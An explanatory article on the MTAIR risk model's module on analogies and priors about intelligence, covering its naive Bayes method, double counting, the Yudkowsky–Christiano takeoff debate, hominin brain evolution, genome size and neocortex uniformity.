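# Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence in the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) Model

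## What the module asks and how it turns analogies into probabilities

Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) is a research project that maps the hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. It builds on a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019 to show how the disputed claims relate to each other. David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander led MTAIR, which started with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and presented its map in a series of posts in 2021. The team wanted to add newer research and later assign probabilities to the claims so that the map could support decisions.

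The team drew the map in Analytica, a program for building quantitative decision models as diagrams. Each node stands for one claim or quantity, and a group of connected nodes makes up a module. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, in a later part of the map, which Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth cover in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), an arrow runs from the expected date of advanced AI to the number of breakthroughs still to come, because an early date would suggest that few remain.

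One of the map's starting points is the module Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence, which Issa Rice and Sammy Martin described in 2021. It concerns how difficult it is to make an intelligent system slightly more intelligent once it has reached roughly the human level. The reference point is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that can, singly or together, do almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks. A marginal intelligence improvement is the next small gain beyond HLMI, and it counts as difficult if it takes much effort or many separate insights.

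Rice and Martin had no HLMI to examine, so they turned to five cases that people in the debate already used as stand-ins: human evolution, the human brain, machine learning, the longer history of AI, and human culture and science. Each supplies checkable claims, for example that intelligence rose unusually fast among hominins (the human line after its split from the chimpanzees), that the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) has much the same structure throughout, or that methods that exploit more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The module also includes general priors, which are broad views about intelligence that a person holds before looking at any of the cases. They cover questions such as whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and whether things other than intelligence set the limits on what an agent can do.

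### The four outputs

The module ends in four claims, which Rice and Martin regard as cruxes, meaning questions whose answer would change someone's conclusion.

| Question | Answer that favours fast progress | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Are marginal improvements difficult at HLMI? | No | HLMI could arrive in a sudden burst |
| Do they become strongly increasingly difficult beyond HLMI? | No | Gains could pay for further gains |
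| Is there an upper limit to intelligence not far above the human level? | No | There is room to keep growing |
| Is previous intelligence the bottleneck for further improvement? | Yes | More intelligent systems would speed up the research |

"Strongly increasingly difficult" here means that the effort needed for each further gain grows exponentially or faster. A slower rise in difficulty need not stop a feedback loop, since a more capable system also does more research and may manage a somewhat harder next step. Rice and Martin set the threshold at exponential growth because difficulty rising that fast would prevent the sustained returns on which the loop depends.

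The last two outputs are easy to misread. The third is labeled in one place as the limit being far above HLMI and in another as a limit being close to the human level, so "yes" can mean opposite things. The fourth is more confusing, because Rice and Martin list "previous intelligence is a bottleneck" among the usual obstacles to explosive growth, while Martin and Eth treat the same claim as a condition for an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress until growth is nearly vertical over a large range.

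Both accounts concern the same node, and the second has the direction right. If progress in AI depends mainly on how intelligent the current systems are, a better system does better research and produces a better successor. If progress depends instead on slow experiments, new factories or data from the physical world, a better system still has to wait for those, and the loop stalls. The obstacle to an explosion is therefore an external bottleneck, which corresponds to answering no to the fourth question. Rice and Martin listed the node's name as an obstacle where they needed its negation. Their own explanation of the node supports this reading, since they write that rapid acceleration is unlikely if an external bottleneck exists.

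### How the classifier works

The two outputs about difficulty come from a naive Bayes classifier, which uses Bayes' theorem to combine pieces of evidence as if they were independent of each other given the hypothesis. The other two outputs are based on the general priors. The steps for the first output are as follows.

1. Choose prior odds between two hypotheses, "improvements at HLMI are easy" and "improvements at HLMI are hard". Even odds are 1.
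2. For each claim from an analogy, estimate how probable it would be in a world where improvements are easy, and how probable in a world where they are hard.
3. Divide the first figure by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. Above 1, the claim supports "easy"; below 1, it supports "hard"; at 1, it has no bearing.
4. Multiply the prior odds by all the ratios. The product is the posterior odds, and dividing it by itself plus one gives a probability.

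In symbols, for claims A, B and so on:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(A | easy) / P(A | hard) × P(B | easy) / P(B | hard) × …

An example with three claims shows the size of the effects. It starts at even odds (50%), and its numbers are illustrative, not MTAIR's own.

| Claim | Probability if easy | Probability if hard | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability of "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominin intelligence accelerated | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 62% |
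| The neocortex is uniform | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 71% |
| Scaling computation wins | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 78% |

None of the three claims is strong evidence, and the last would be more likely true than false even if improvements were hard. Together, though, they raise a person's probability from 50% to 78%.

The table treats each claim as certain, but people are rarely certain. Suppose somebody gives the hominin acceleration 90% credence. If the acceleration did not happen, that is evidence that improvements are hard, because its absence has a probability of 0.2 if improvements are easy and 0.5 if they are hard. This ratio of 0.4 lowers the probability that improvements are easy from 50% to 28.6%. One standard method weights the posteriors with and without the acceleration by the credence in each case. That gives 0.9 × 61.5% + 0.1 × 28.6%, or about 58%, compared with 62% for a person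 who is certain the acceleration happened. At 65% credence, the probability would stay at 50%, because 65% (the average of 0.8 and 0.5) is the probability this person should have given the acceleration before seeing any fossils.

The method therefore treats the truth of a claim separately from its relevance to HLMI. People who study fossils, brains or the record of AI research can judge whether the claim is true. How much it matters for HLMI depends on the likelihood ratio, which studying fossils, for example, cannot settle alone. Rice and Martin adopted the classifier because they thought that claims about the analogous domains were often much more certain than the relevance of those claims to HLMI.

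Two people can reach the same probability for different reasons. One accepts the ratio of 1.6 but has only 65% credence that hominin intelligence accelerated. The other is sure that it did, but thinks the acceleration is just as likely whether improving machines is easy or hard. Both stay at 50%, and in an ordinary debate they would probably sound alike. Better fossil skulls and more accurate dating could change the first person's estimate, while the second would need an argument that evolution and AI development face similar problems.

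### Double counting

The word "naive" refers to the independence assumption, which may not hold in this example. The assumption implies that, in a world where improvements are easy, learning that the neocortex is uniform should not change the estimate of whether scaling computation wins. But the two claims might both be true because a simple learning procedure produces most of intelligence when it has enough units to run on. If so, that shared reason should count only once, which makes the odds 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 and lowers the probability from 78% to 71%.

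Most real cases lie between full overlap and no overlap. The exact rule is to estimate how probable the scaling claim is, given that the neocortex is uniform, first assuming improvements are easy and then assuming they are hard. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8, the third ratio shrinks from 1.5 to about 1.19, and the result is 74%.

The error of seven percentage points grows with the number of claims. Five claims, one from each analogy area and each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability from 50% to 88%. If all five expressed one underlying fact, the correct probability would be 60%. This module is at risk of this error because the same few writers often used several of the analogies to support one picture of intelligence.

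*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), which Martin later co-wrote, argues that one cannot just tally the arguments for a position, because their underlying assumptions almost always overlap substantially. A naive Bayes classifier improves on a tally by giving strong evidence more weight than weak evidence, but it also ignores this overlap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified. It explains that modelers do this anyway because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

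With only five analogy areas, correcting for the overlap looks manageable. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating MTAIR's work, describes several methods, two of which suit this case. A modeler can add a node for the shared cause, here "a simple learning procedure does most of the work", and make both claims depend on it. Alternatively, the modeler can calculate the result under no overlap and under full overlap and report the range, which is 71% to 78% in the example. If a decision is the same at both ends of the range, the modeler doesn't need to know the correlation.

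### An objection to analogies as such

Some critics would not use analogies as inputs at all. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments, and that speakers often intend them as arguments. He thinks analogies give listeners a detailed picture of future AI without any credible model behind it, and that people choose them selectively. One of his examples, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra took from a podcast, compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that may one day turn on its keeper. Barnett asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever.

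The classifier partly answers this objection, because anyone who enters an analogy has to state how likely the facts would be if the favoured conclusion were false. A comparison that only sets a mood can't meet that requirement. Chimpanzees attack people whether or not AI turns out safe, so unless somebody can name a general fact about minds that shapes both chimpanzees and AI systems, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analogy doesn't change the probability. For hominin evolution, one possible fact of this kind is the difficulty of improving intelligence by any process. Barnett accepts that an analogy can serve as one example in a reference class, but he calls such arguments weak until someone makes them rigorous by searching for all the relevant examples, whether or not they support the conclusion.

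The reply fails on that last requirement. A person who enters five analogies that support their view and omits five that don't will get a high probability even if the arithmetic is correct. Rice and Martin took their five areas from a literature review, so the module inherits whatever selection the participants in the debate had already made.

Barnett had offered his own expectations as a simple extension of current trends. Manheim, one of MTAIR's leaders, replied that without an explicit model this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and that an analogy at least lets others see what the argument is. He granted that analogies can be slippery and would benefit from concrete predictions.

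### Where the outputs go

The four outputs feed into the part of the map about takeoff, the transition from AI just below HLMI to AI far above it. Martin and Eth distinguish two ways takeoff could be abrupt. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability around HLMI, far above the earlier trend, that does not come from self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is driven by AI improving AI, and it may start only after a period of slower growth.

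The first output matters most for the discontinuity. If improvements at HLMI are difficult, many separate breakthroughs probably remain, and the last is a small step from a system that is already nearly as useful. If only a few remain, the last one may account for much of the progress to HLMI. Martin and Eth roughly define "few" as up to two new paradigms and up to nine lesser breakthroughs, and a "huge number" as more than ten paradigms and a hundred breakthroughs.

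For an intelligence explosion through software, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* requires HLMI and three further conditions:

- marginal improvements are not strongly increasingly difficult;
- no limit on intelligence, or on what a general intelligence can do in practice, lies barely above the human level;
- previous intelligence is the bottleneck for further improvement, as opposed to physical processes that nobody can speed up.

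All three software conditions have to hold. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is about 34%. Martin and Eth also describe a hardware path, in which HLMI systems design and produce more hardware, which runs more HLMI systems, and so on. This path needs hardware gains to stay affordable but doesn't need any single system to become more intelligent, so an explosion is still possible if the software conditions fail.

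Martin and Eth use these categories to summarise their reading of the public positions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk; Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher; Robin Hanson, an economist; and a generic sceptic. "Hyperbolic" growth means that each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
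| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
| HLMI spread over many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree about the explosion but disagree about the discontinuity, which the first output captures. Christiano finds it implausible that a few key insights will fall into place, and Rice and Martin translate this into the claim that improvements at HLMI are difficult. Hanson and the sceptic both reject an explosion but disagree widely about growth. For the case without an explosion, Martin and Eth start from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which on their own would suggest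 that the economy comes to double in days to weeks. They then adjust for difficulty and for the upper limit. The table doesn't show which of the three conditions for an explosion a sceptic denies, so one who believes in external bottlenecks gets the same entry as one who believes in a low upper limit.

Martin and Eth thought the bottleneck node probably needed more internal detail, because many physical processes might hold up research and people disagree a lot about them. They also treated intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one scale, though they acknowledged that no such scale exists.

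### What happened to the numbers

In 2021 the quantitative half of MTAIR was still largely a plan. The team meant to collect probabilities from experts, let users replace them with their own, and run the map many times with random draws to get a distribution of outcomes. Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble worked on the first step, finding out whether experts meant the same things by the same words. Asking for the date of HLMI is little use if respondents define it differently or reject the concept. They chose pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. A participant sorts cards with AI safety terms into groups and explains the grouping aloud, while the interviewer asks about relations and missing terms. At the time of writing, they had tried their methods only within the team.

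The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial software version that can incorporate probability estimates. But no version of the analogies module with expert values seems to have followed, so each user must still supply the likelihood ratios central to it. The thesis chapter says MTAIR gathered estimates through structured expert interviews, which fits poorly with the team's account from 2021.

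The numbers that did appear are for a different argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Martin and his co-authors built an Analytica model of it for *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The model multiplies six probabilities, with estimates from Carlsmith and from reviewers whom the funder Open Philanthropy had recruited. The reviewers' median implied a 9.15% risk of catastrophe, with very large differences between individuals. None of the six premises is about how hard it is to improve an intelligence. The model does use analogies as "outside views", such as the comparison of AI to a second intelligent species, but the user rates how strongly each one supports the conclusion and gives it a relative weight. This weighting avoids the compounding that makes double counting such a serious problem in a naive Bayes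 classifier, but it also stops independent arguments from reinforcing each other. Three arguments that each point to 70% average out at 70%, whereas the classifier, starting from even odds, would reach 93%.

The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* used language models to reduce the work of turning an argument into a formal model, which it estimated took 200 to 400 expert-hours by hand. The language models extracted first the argument's structure from a text and then its probabilities. Early attempts produced plausible networks, but some arrows pointed backwards and the structure varied between runs. The main test case was again Carlsmith's argument.

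Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and focused on misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some scenarios of lost control. Elicitation was still a bottleneck because participants wanted experts who know both the domain and how AI is developing, and found few of them. The discussion therefore turned to using professional forecasters, and even language models, instead. Many participants also expected the field to need several models, since agreement between models with different assumptions is more informative than agreement between overlapping arguments.

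## Human evolution as evidence about the difficulty of intelligence

Human evolution is one of the most common comparisons in this debate because no other known process has produced human-level intelligence. Rice and Martin took the module's argument from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks how much extra intelligence a process gains per extra unit of effort.

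If those returns had fallen sharply, each improvement to the hominin brain should have taken far longer than the one before, perhaps ten times as long. Yudkowsky sees no such slowdown. By his rough dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early hominin, from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Evolution is also a crude process. It cannot plan, and a mutation that raises its carrier's fitness (expected number of surviving offspring) by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Yudkowsky argues that if such a process kept producing improvements at a steady pace, researchers who can plan should do so too, and AI systems that use each improvement to find the next should speed up.

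The time between two fossils doesn't show how much intelligence changed between them, so most of the improvement might have come before *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky answers this objection partly with an argument about energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%, and further thinking brought little advantage, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominin brains instead grew about fourfold, so extra thinking must have kept bringing an advantage. The increase was also modest, which counts against the idea that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky concedes that the argument shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

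He also points to the lack of rivals. If each step were much harder than the last, the leading species would slow down and others would nearly catch up. Chimpanzees would have had time to evolve a simple protolanguage while hominins were evolving complex syntax. This argument is weaker, because hominins had close rivals, including the Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago. The gap between humans and other living animals may be due as much to extinction as to the returns on intelligence.

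### Gains and selection pressure

The module splits the argument into two nodes. The selection node is the claim that hominins did not face hugely more selection pressure for intelligence than earlier primates did. The acceleration node is the claim that intelligence rose faster and faster up to *Homo sapiens*.

Selection pressure for intelligence is the extent to which more intelligent animals leave more offspring. We can learn little from a fast rise in intelligence until we divide its rate by the selection pressure behind it. In this illustration, hominins gain ten units of intelligence in a tenth of the time earlier primates needed.

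| | Earlier primates | Hominins, same pressure | Hominins, twentyfold pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (million years) | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain in intelligence | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of selection acting on intelligence | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Selection spent (duration × share) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Gain per unit of selection | 20 | 200 | 10 |

If selection pressure stayed the same, improvement became ten times easier. If the pressure rose tenfold, the difficulty didn't change, and if it rose twentyfold, improvement became twice as hard. The fossils would look the same in all three cases.

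Rice and Martin treat the acceleration node as evidence that could hold even if the selection node is false. Even if selection hardly acted on intelligence before the hominins, a rapid speed-up within the hominin line would be less likely if improvements became much harder near the human level. But this inference holds only if selection pressure on intelligence stayed fairly steady during that time, and Yudkowsky writes that it "almost certainly increased". The more hominins did with their brains, the more their competition with each other depended on brains. He therefore accepts that brain size could have grown at an accelerating rate with merely constant returns.

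The classifier's independence assumption therefore fails for these two nodes. If selection pressure rose steeply, the selection node is false and the acceleration node provides much weaker evidence.

Yudkowsky also argues that returns cannot have collapsed, however much selection pressure rose. If the advantage from a typical mutation fell from 3% to 0.03%, its chance of spreading would fall from 6% to 0.06%. The spread would take about 87,500 generations, or more than two million years, so evolution would nearly have stopped. This argument limits how small the fitness gain from each mutation could have been, but the question is how much intelligence each mutation added. Under stronger selection, a small cognitive edge can bring many more offspring. Yudkowsky allows for this in the case of sexual selection, where everyone competes for the cleverest mate, but considers it a strained explanation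 of the whole record.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) disputes the comparison on the basis of how natural selection works. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up a culture. Selection shaped chimpanzees for other tasks, which overlap only partly with the abilities that later made humans powerful. Because there was almost no selection for those abilities, it would not be surprising if a simple change could greatly improve them in a chimpanzee. Selection also cannot favor skills just because distant descendants will need them. And it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when the group gains enormously.

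Christiano argues that, in general, evolution gradually changes the traits it is selecting for but can change other traits very quickly. AI developers aim for usefulness all along. If an easy change makes systems much more useful, developers should adopt it early, while the systems are still weak, which would leave no sudden leap for later.

He also argued that the strength of the human case as evidence for sudden AI progress is limited by how plausible the story about selection would have seemed in advance. Suppose there was a 50% chance, before looking at humans, that evolution would neglect the relevant abilities and then produce a leap once it began to select for them. A leap would then have been at least 50% likely even if AI progress is always gradual, so the likelihood ratio in favour of sudden progress is at most 2, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 67%. If the chance was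 only 10%, the ratio could reach 10 and the probability 91%.

In a 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had not been optimizing for general ability, but he thought this made little difference. A modest number of genetic changes to an ape had still produced an animal that could build nuclear power plants, even though none of its ancestors had been selected for that ability. He argued that a small addition to some designs can therefore bring a very broad gain, and that AI developers could find such an addition late, after investing heavily in systems without it.

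Christiano can accept that such designs exist. A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on this exchange, grants that simple changes to chimpanzees probably were available and asks why humans would fail to find the equivalent changes in AI. The essay, however, gives only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. It gives a 50% chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture.

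One reason for the low figure is that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such networks. Another is that a training algorithm, rather than a human designer, settles the details of a modern system, so researchers may not notice what is missing. Developers may also train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as they did with the language model GPT-3. This last point weakens Christiano's contrast the most, because such training, like evolution, optimises for one thing and produces another. He responds that the AI field as a whole still looks for usefulness, even if a single training run does not optimise for it. The essay also concedes that people can fill in for an AI system's missing skills, so a partly capable system is already useful, whereas an animal has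 to be competent at everything it needs to survive.

### Is the dispute about difficulty?

Rice and Martin reduce this dispute to one unstated belief on each side. In their scheme, Christiano denies that human evolution shows a massive gain under constant optimisation for intelligence, holds "implicit belief A" about AI progress, and expects continuous change. Yudkowsky accepts that it does, holds "implicit belief B", and expects a discontinuity. In the module, A and B are beliefs about how difficult marginal improvements are at HLMI and beyond.

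This scheme is about half right for Yudkowsky. His conclusion concerns the returns on cognitive effort, but his argument doesn't require selection to have been constant, and he says it wasn't. The scheme fits Christiano's argument badly. He allows that a simple change might have made chimpanzees far better at technology, which comes close to saying that the improvement was easy. He expects gradual progress in AI because developers will collect such gains as they become available. In the classifier, that argument should move the likelihood ratio for evolution towards 1, and it gives no support to the hypothesis that improvements are hard. His doubt that a few key insights will suffice for HLMI does concern difficulty, but it doesn't follow from his account of chimpanzees.

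### What the fossils show

Researchers estimate the brain size of extinct hominins from the volume inside the skull. The figures below come from two reviews, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024).

| Hominin | Approximate date | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | 7 million years ago | About 350 ml |
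| *Australopithecus* | 3 million years ago | About 450 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals | Late Paleolithic | 1,350–1,500 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 years ago | About 430 ml |

On these figures, brain volume grew by about 6% per million years until *Australopithecus* and by roughly 47% per million years afterwards. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) also found evidence of acceleration, after allowing for evolutionary relationships between species. It compared four models of how hominin brain size changed relative to body size. The best model combined a trend towards larger brains with acceleration. By the usual measure, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, it had about 18 times the support of a model with the trend alone.

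Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated changes in brain size within species from differences between species. They found that the increase in relative brain size over about seven million years came from increases within species, which were faster in more recent lineages. Differences between species were associated with body mass, not time. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* had also found mostly gradual increases, with 64% or 88% of the trend arising within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises. The rest came from the arrival of larger-brained *Homo* species and the disappearance of smaller-brained hominins.

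The 2023 review contradicts the claim that this growth was smooth. It reports a rapid fourfold enlargement of the brain but also repeated periods of stasis, both regionally and across the Old World, which it describes as a poor match for a steady process within species. Sparse fossils and disputed species boundaries make this hard to settle. The module doesn't depend much on the answer, because Yudkowsky assumes a fairly smooth curve in his 2013 argument and Christiano expects smooth change in any trait under selection.

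Body size is another source of error, because larger animals tend to have larger brains. Gardner, Püschel and colleagues (2026) analysed 386 specimens from 21 taxa in *Competing models of hominin body size evolution* and found strong evidence that body mass increased markedly in later *Homo*. Part of the growth in raw brain volume therefore reflects bigger bodies. The 2019 and 2024 studies correct for this, but their corrections depend on the accuracy of the body-mass estimates.

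A larger problem is that the acceleration node concerns intelligence, and brain volume is a poor measure of it in the later part of the record. Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of *Homo sapiens*, and possibly larger. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain smaller than that of a typical *Australopithecus*. The average *Homo sapiens* brain has shrunk since the late Paleolithic, so farming, writing and science all appeared after brain volume had peaked. Yudkowsky takes the Neanderthal evidence to mean that selection for brain size itself has not been strong in recent evolutionary history. Either extra thinking no longer led to more offspring, or extra neurons no longer produced much extra thinking. The second explanation would be a sign that intelligence is difficult to increase near the human level, but skull measurements are not enough to establish which is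 correct.

We also can't tell from the skulls how strong the selection pressure was. Growth of 47% per million years is only about 0.001% per 25-year generation, which could have come from weak, steady selection or from strong selection that kept changing direction. A reasonable reader can therefore be confident that growth in relative brain size accelerated, somewhat less confident that growth in intelligence did, and quite unsure how strong selection was. Since the likelihood ratio depends on the selection pressure, it should stay close to 1 even for someone who accepts all the fossil evidence.

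### From hominins to machines

Even if we knew how human intelligence evolved, we would not know whether AI development faces the same obstacles in the same order. Rice and Martin raise the concern that language appeared very late in human evolution, while developers have trained AI systems on it from a much earlier stage. If adding language to a nearly complete ape brain is what made it so powerful, AI systems have received language before many of the other components, and its effect may be spread over a longer period. If those other components were essential, a sudden gain in capability could still come when developers add them. Rice and Martin do not choose between these possibilities and leave the adjustment to the classifier.

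Yudkowsky tries to draw lessons from evolution about AI engineering without assuming that the two processes are alike. Engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as the freely rotating wheel, so he expects each stage to be easier for them than for evolution. He imagines that engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. This would astonish him, because evolution needed far longer for the earlier stage and because humans share most of their brain structure with chimpanzees. If it happened, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* with a very different design, using a method that did not extend to human abilities. This exception is more relevant than it looked in 2013, because language models acquired language without first acquiring the physical skills of an ape, and evolution's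 timetable is a weak guide to systems developed so differently.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a cause peculiar to evolution. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden and broad jump in an AI's capabilities.) Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and only slow genetic change carries over. Humans found a way to pass on what they had learned. AI developers can already save and copy a trained system, so they have no comparable loss to overcome. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper partly answers this argument by suggesting that humans may have crossed only a small part of the threshold, since they still cannot transfer a complete skill from one brain to another. Pope's point explains why the human leap need not recur, but other thresholds could remain.

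### Evolution as a measure of computation

MTAIR also uses evolution to estimate when HLMI will arrive. One possible route is to evolve HLMI inside a computer, which requires enough computation and a suitable environment. The hard paths hypothesis is that environments rarely select straightforwardly for general intelligence. It is less likely if marginal improvements near the human level are easy, so its probability depends partly on the analogies module. It is more likely if there was a "hard step" between the first neurons and humans, meaning a step that would not occur on most Earth-like planets.

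The existence of humans cannot rule out a hard step in the evolution of intelligence, because observers exist only on planets where evolution produced them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. The few who succeed will, on average, have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones. By the same reasoning, hard steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. The interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to plausibly contain one, so any hard step probably came earlier.

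The evolutionary anchor is an estimate of how much computation this route would need:

computation needed = (computation in brains + computation to simulate the environment) × luck ÷ speed-up

The figure for brains is the time since the first neurons multiplied by the average number of neurons alive and the computation each performs. Luck equals 1 if there was no hard step and is larger if evolution on Earth succeeded unusually fast. The speed-up accounts for the computation engineers could save by using smaller populations, fewer generations and tests shorter than a lifetime. MTAIR adapted the anchor from Cotra, who estimated about 10^41 arithmetic operations. She left out the speed-up because she was using the figure as a rough upper bound. With a luck factor of 10 and a speed-up of 10,000, her estimate would fall to 10^38.

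If evolution hardly selected for intelligence before the hominins, as Christiano assumes, engineers who select for it from the start could need far fewer generations. That would lower the evolutionary anchor and bring forward the expected arrival of HLMI, although the same premise weakens the case for a sudden leap when HLMI arrives.

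## The human brain, and whether intelligence is one thing

Rice and Martin treat the human brain as a separate analogy because researchers can examine it directly, whereas they have to infer the history of human intelligence from skulls. The analogy has three nodes, each a claim: a small genome specifies the brain, neuroscience points to one simple algorithm, and small changes to human cognition can bring large improvements. In their model, each claim, if true, makes it more likely that improvements are easy at HLMI.

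### The genome as a limit on complexity

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters and carries two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky argues that so little DNA can only specify a fairly simple design. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome is too small to list them one by one, so it must encode rules by which a brain grows and learns. Cotra used a similar idea in the genome anchor, one of her estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. It ties the number of parameters (adjustable values) in an AI model to the number of bytes in the genome.

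A reader of Rice and Martin's post objected that the real limit could be much looser, because the environment supplies a lot of the information. The visual cortex, for example, doesn't develop well in a child who receives no visual input. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses this case in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers an essay by Chollet, an AI researcher. Children have always grown up with light, he writes, so there was no selection for genes that could manage without it. The fact that development depends on an input therefore doesn't show how much information the input carries, or whether genes could have replaced it.

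The objection is strong against any limit on the complexity of an adult brain. It is weaker against the argument about design, since AI developers can also supply text, images and practice, and what they have to work out corresponds more closely to the genome. But the genome's 750 megabytes is still about as much text as a thousand novels. A short design can also be hard to find, just as a twenty-character password is practically impossible to guess.

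Nobody disputes the size of the genome, so this node's effect depends entirely on the likelihood ratio. A mouse has a genome nearly as large as ours, which suggests that total size has little to do with how hard it is to get from one level of intelligence to the next. The difference between humans and chimpanzees is better evidence that improvements are easy. Yudkowsky says the two share 95% of their genetic material, which leaves a difference of at most 38 megabytes, and much of that presumably has nothing to do with the brain. But this largely repeats the argument from human evolution, so anyone who has already counted that argument should give this one little extra weight.

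### One algorithm or many parts

If the neocortex has the same structure throughout, one general learning procedure may produce most of our intelligence, and more of the same tissue should bring more intelligence. Rice and Martin cite two cases of brain tissue taking on work usually done elsewhere. In experiments on ferrets, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the auditory thalamus, the brain's relay station for sound. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes, apparently using regions that normally handle vision. On the other hand, the cortex has distinct regions with different functions, and they lie in much the same places in everybody.

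The two observations are compatible. If the cortex were uniform but the nerves from the eyes and ears always arrived at the same points, everyone would still develop the same map, so the fixed layout is weaker evidence against a common algorithm than it first appears. The fact that one region can take over another's job is also limited evidence for a common algorithm, because the region may do the new job less well. Yudkowsky himself expects the visual cortex to contain much genetic machinery that makes it better at vision than generic cortex would be. He writes that if it were a blank slate, it should adapt easily to the eyes of an octopus.

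Comparing birds with mammals can test how much the arrangement of neurons matters. Their lineages separated more than 300 million years ago. The mammalian neocortex arranges its neurons in six layers and vertical columns, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, groups them into clusters instead. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared two birds and two primates with matching neuron counts.

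| Animal | Neurons (billions) | Brain mass (grams) | Reports of tool use in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 | 30.2 | Yes |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 | 20.7 | Yes |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 | 15.7 | None found |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 | 8.8 | None found |

The researchers collected reports of how each animal and its close relatives behave in the wild, and removed details that would reveal which were birds. They asked online workers to rate the "cognitive complexity" of the behaviour, and analysed answers from the 77 (83 in the summary) who had understood the task. On tool use, which the raters considered the most informative category, the two larger-brained animals scored about 3.6 points above the smaller-brained ones, and the monkey and the macaw were only 0.1 points apart. Primates scored higher on navigation, and birds scored somewhat higher on social behaviour. AI Impacts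 concluded that the data weakly support the view that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities.

"Weakly" is the right word because tool use accounts for nearly all of the larger brains' advantage. On navigation, the smaller-brained animals scored about half a point higher on average across the four comparisons. The grey parrot's low tool-use score also reflects a lack of reports, since captive grey parrots do use tools. With two birds and two primates, the study can provide some evidence against one architecture being greatly superior, but it cannot show that neuron count determines intelligence.

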